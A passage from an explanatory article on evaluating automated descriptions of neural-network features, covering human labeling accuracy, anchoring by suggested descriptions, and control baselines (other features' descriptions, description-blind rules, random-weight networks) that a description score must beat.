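To check the labels, one of DECODE's developers spent about eight hours judging 233 features, with a language model's opinions for comparison. Sorting features by score alone recognised only 10% of the noisy ones and classed 58% of them as well-explained. The three researchers recognised between 67% and 87% of the noisy features. But the sorting used a cutoff of 0.35 on a scale where chance is 0.5, and a stricter cutoff might have caught more of them.

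The human labels also contained many errors. Kim and colleagues scored the labels with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories so that rare ones count equally. Sorting by scores got 0.36, and the individual researchers got between 0.37 and 0.41. Most of the researchers' errors came from the classifier, since the labels they gave by hand scored between 0.60 and 0.65. Combining all three researchers' labels gave 0.62. The percentages for the whole set of features are therefore rough, and the reference labels are largely one person's judgement.

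People's reading of the passages can also depend on what they see first. One researcher read the language models' descriptions before the passages, and later reclassified three features from badly explained to well explained. For one of them, the suggested theme was "missing", and on a second look the researcher found it in phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues suspect that the suggestion influenced the judgement, though the pattern may have been real. The two researchers who studied the passages before the descriptions did not show this tendency.

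### What a score has to beat

Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a description. It must be higher than the best score from any rule that ignores the description, and it must fall to that level or below when the scorer gets another feature's description. Heap and colleagues add a comparison with random networks. Suppose a feature's description scores 0.80 on detection, and the controls give these invented results:

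| Control | Score |
|---|---|
| Description of a different feature | 0.52 |
| Best rule that ignores the description, such as one based on passage length | 0.58 |
| Typical feature of a network with random weights | 0.78 |

The first two results show that the scorer used the description and that the description helped. Given the third, a score of 0.80 is not evidence that the feature depends on anything the network learned. If the best rule had reached 0.85 instead, the 0.80 would be hard to interpret even with the other controls.

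Removing shortcuts is better than measuring them. For fuzzing, Chen suggests copying the pattern of marks from a correct item onto each wrong one. Marks in the middle would then be equally common in correct and wrong items, so the middle-token rule would score 0.5, as would any other rule based only on the marks. Chen worked this out mathematically but did not build such a test.

A high score that passes the first two controls is evidence that a feature can be described to a language model. It is evidence that the feature can be described to people only as far as language models and people agree as readers, and the recent comparisons cover a few dozen features. A language model may also be able to apply a description that the tester can't, such as one that mentions Vieta's formulas. The score doesn't reflect whether the tested model answered correctly, so a description could score 0.95 even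 if the model does no worse than usual on the questions that fit it.
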